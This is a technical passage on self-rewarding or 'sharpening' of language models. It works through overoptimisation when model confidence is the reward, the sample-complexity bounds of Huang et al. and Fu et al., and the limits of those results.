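Accuracy rises at first because the rare wrong answers disappear, then falls as the most common wrong answer displaces the correct one. This is ordinary overoptimisation, with the model's confidence as the proxy. Updating the reward makes it happen much faster.

An anchor is also less reliable here. When the reward is frozen, any anchor stops the exponent at 1 + 1/β. When the reward is updated, each round gives

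exponent_{t+1} = [(1 + η) × exponent_t + ηβ] / (1 + ηβ),

which converges only if β is greater than 1, to β/(β − 1). With a weaker anchor, the exponent grows without limit.

### When sharpening helps

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They assume that the starting model's most likely response is good, but that the model rarely produces it and finding it takes a lot of computation. Training can then make the response easy to produce without adding outside information. They count a model as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives almost all its probability to the starting model's top response. In the example above, the model trained with the updated reward meets this standard on its prompt after ten rounds, but its most likely answer is wrong.

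The number of samples needed depends on κ, the average over prompts of 1/π_0(y*), where y* is the top response to each prompt. Prompts whose top response is unlikely dominate this average. If the top response has a probability of 1% on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, κ is about 10,100, compared with 100 if the probability were 1% on every prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples from the starting model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to κ/ε² in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Imitating the most likely of N samples comes close to this limit, with N around κ/ε.

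The analysis of reinforcement learning on the same reward also requires a margin, meaning the top response must be more likely than every other by at least a fixed factor. With deliberate exploration, the number of samples needed may depend on how hard the set of possible models is to explore, rather than on κ.

The evidence for the premise is mixed. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, kept the one with the highest probability, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. Across seven models and six tasks, the selected responses were more accurate than greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations and less accurate in 18. Mistral 7B improved by 26% in relative terms on a set of mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5 lost 12% on GSM8K. Greedy decoding is a demanding baseline because it already favours likely responses,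 but a developer still can't assume that the premise holds for a new model or task.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds, with log π_t as the reward and π_t as the reference. They first prove that after a single round with n samples, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top response no more than half the probability can be as high as about √(κ/n). After T rounds, the share on which that response gets at most 1 − δ is no more than about

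(1/(mδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here m is the smallest lead of the top response in log-probability, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. Both must be above zero, and the set of available models must contain the exact update.

Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, because the term with κ shrinks exponentially with T. But c covers the starting model too, so κ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model that rarely produces its top response has a small c, so the bound stays large however many rounds follow.

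The theorem also requires very large steps, with η at least of order √n. With 10,000 samples, that means an exponent of about 100 after one exact round. On the prompt with the 40% wrong answer and the 35% correct one, the correct answer's probability falls to about one in a million. Further exact rounds can't reverse this, because raising probabilities to a power never changes which response is the most likely.
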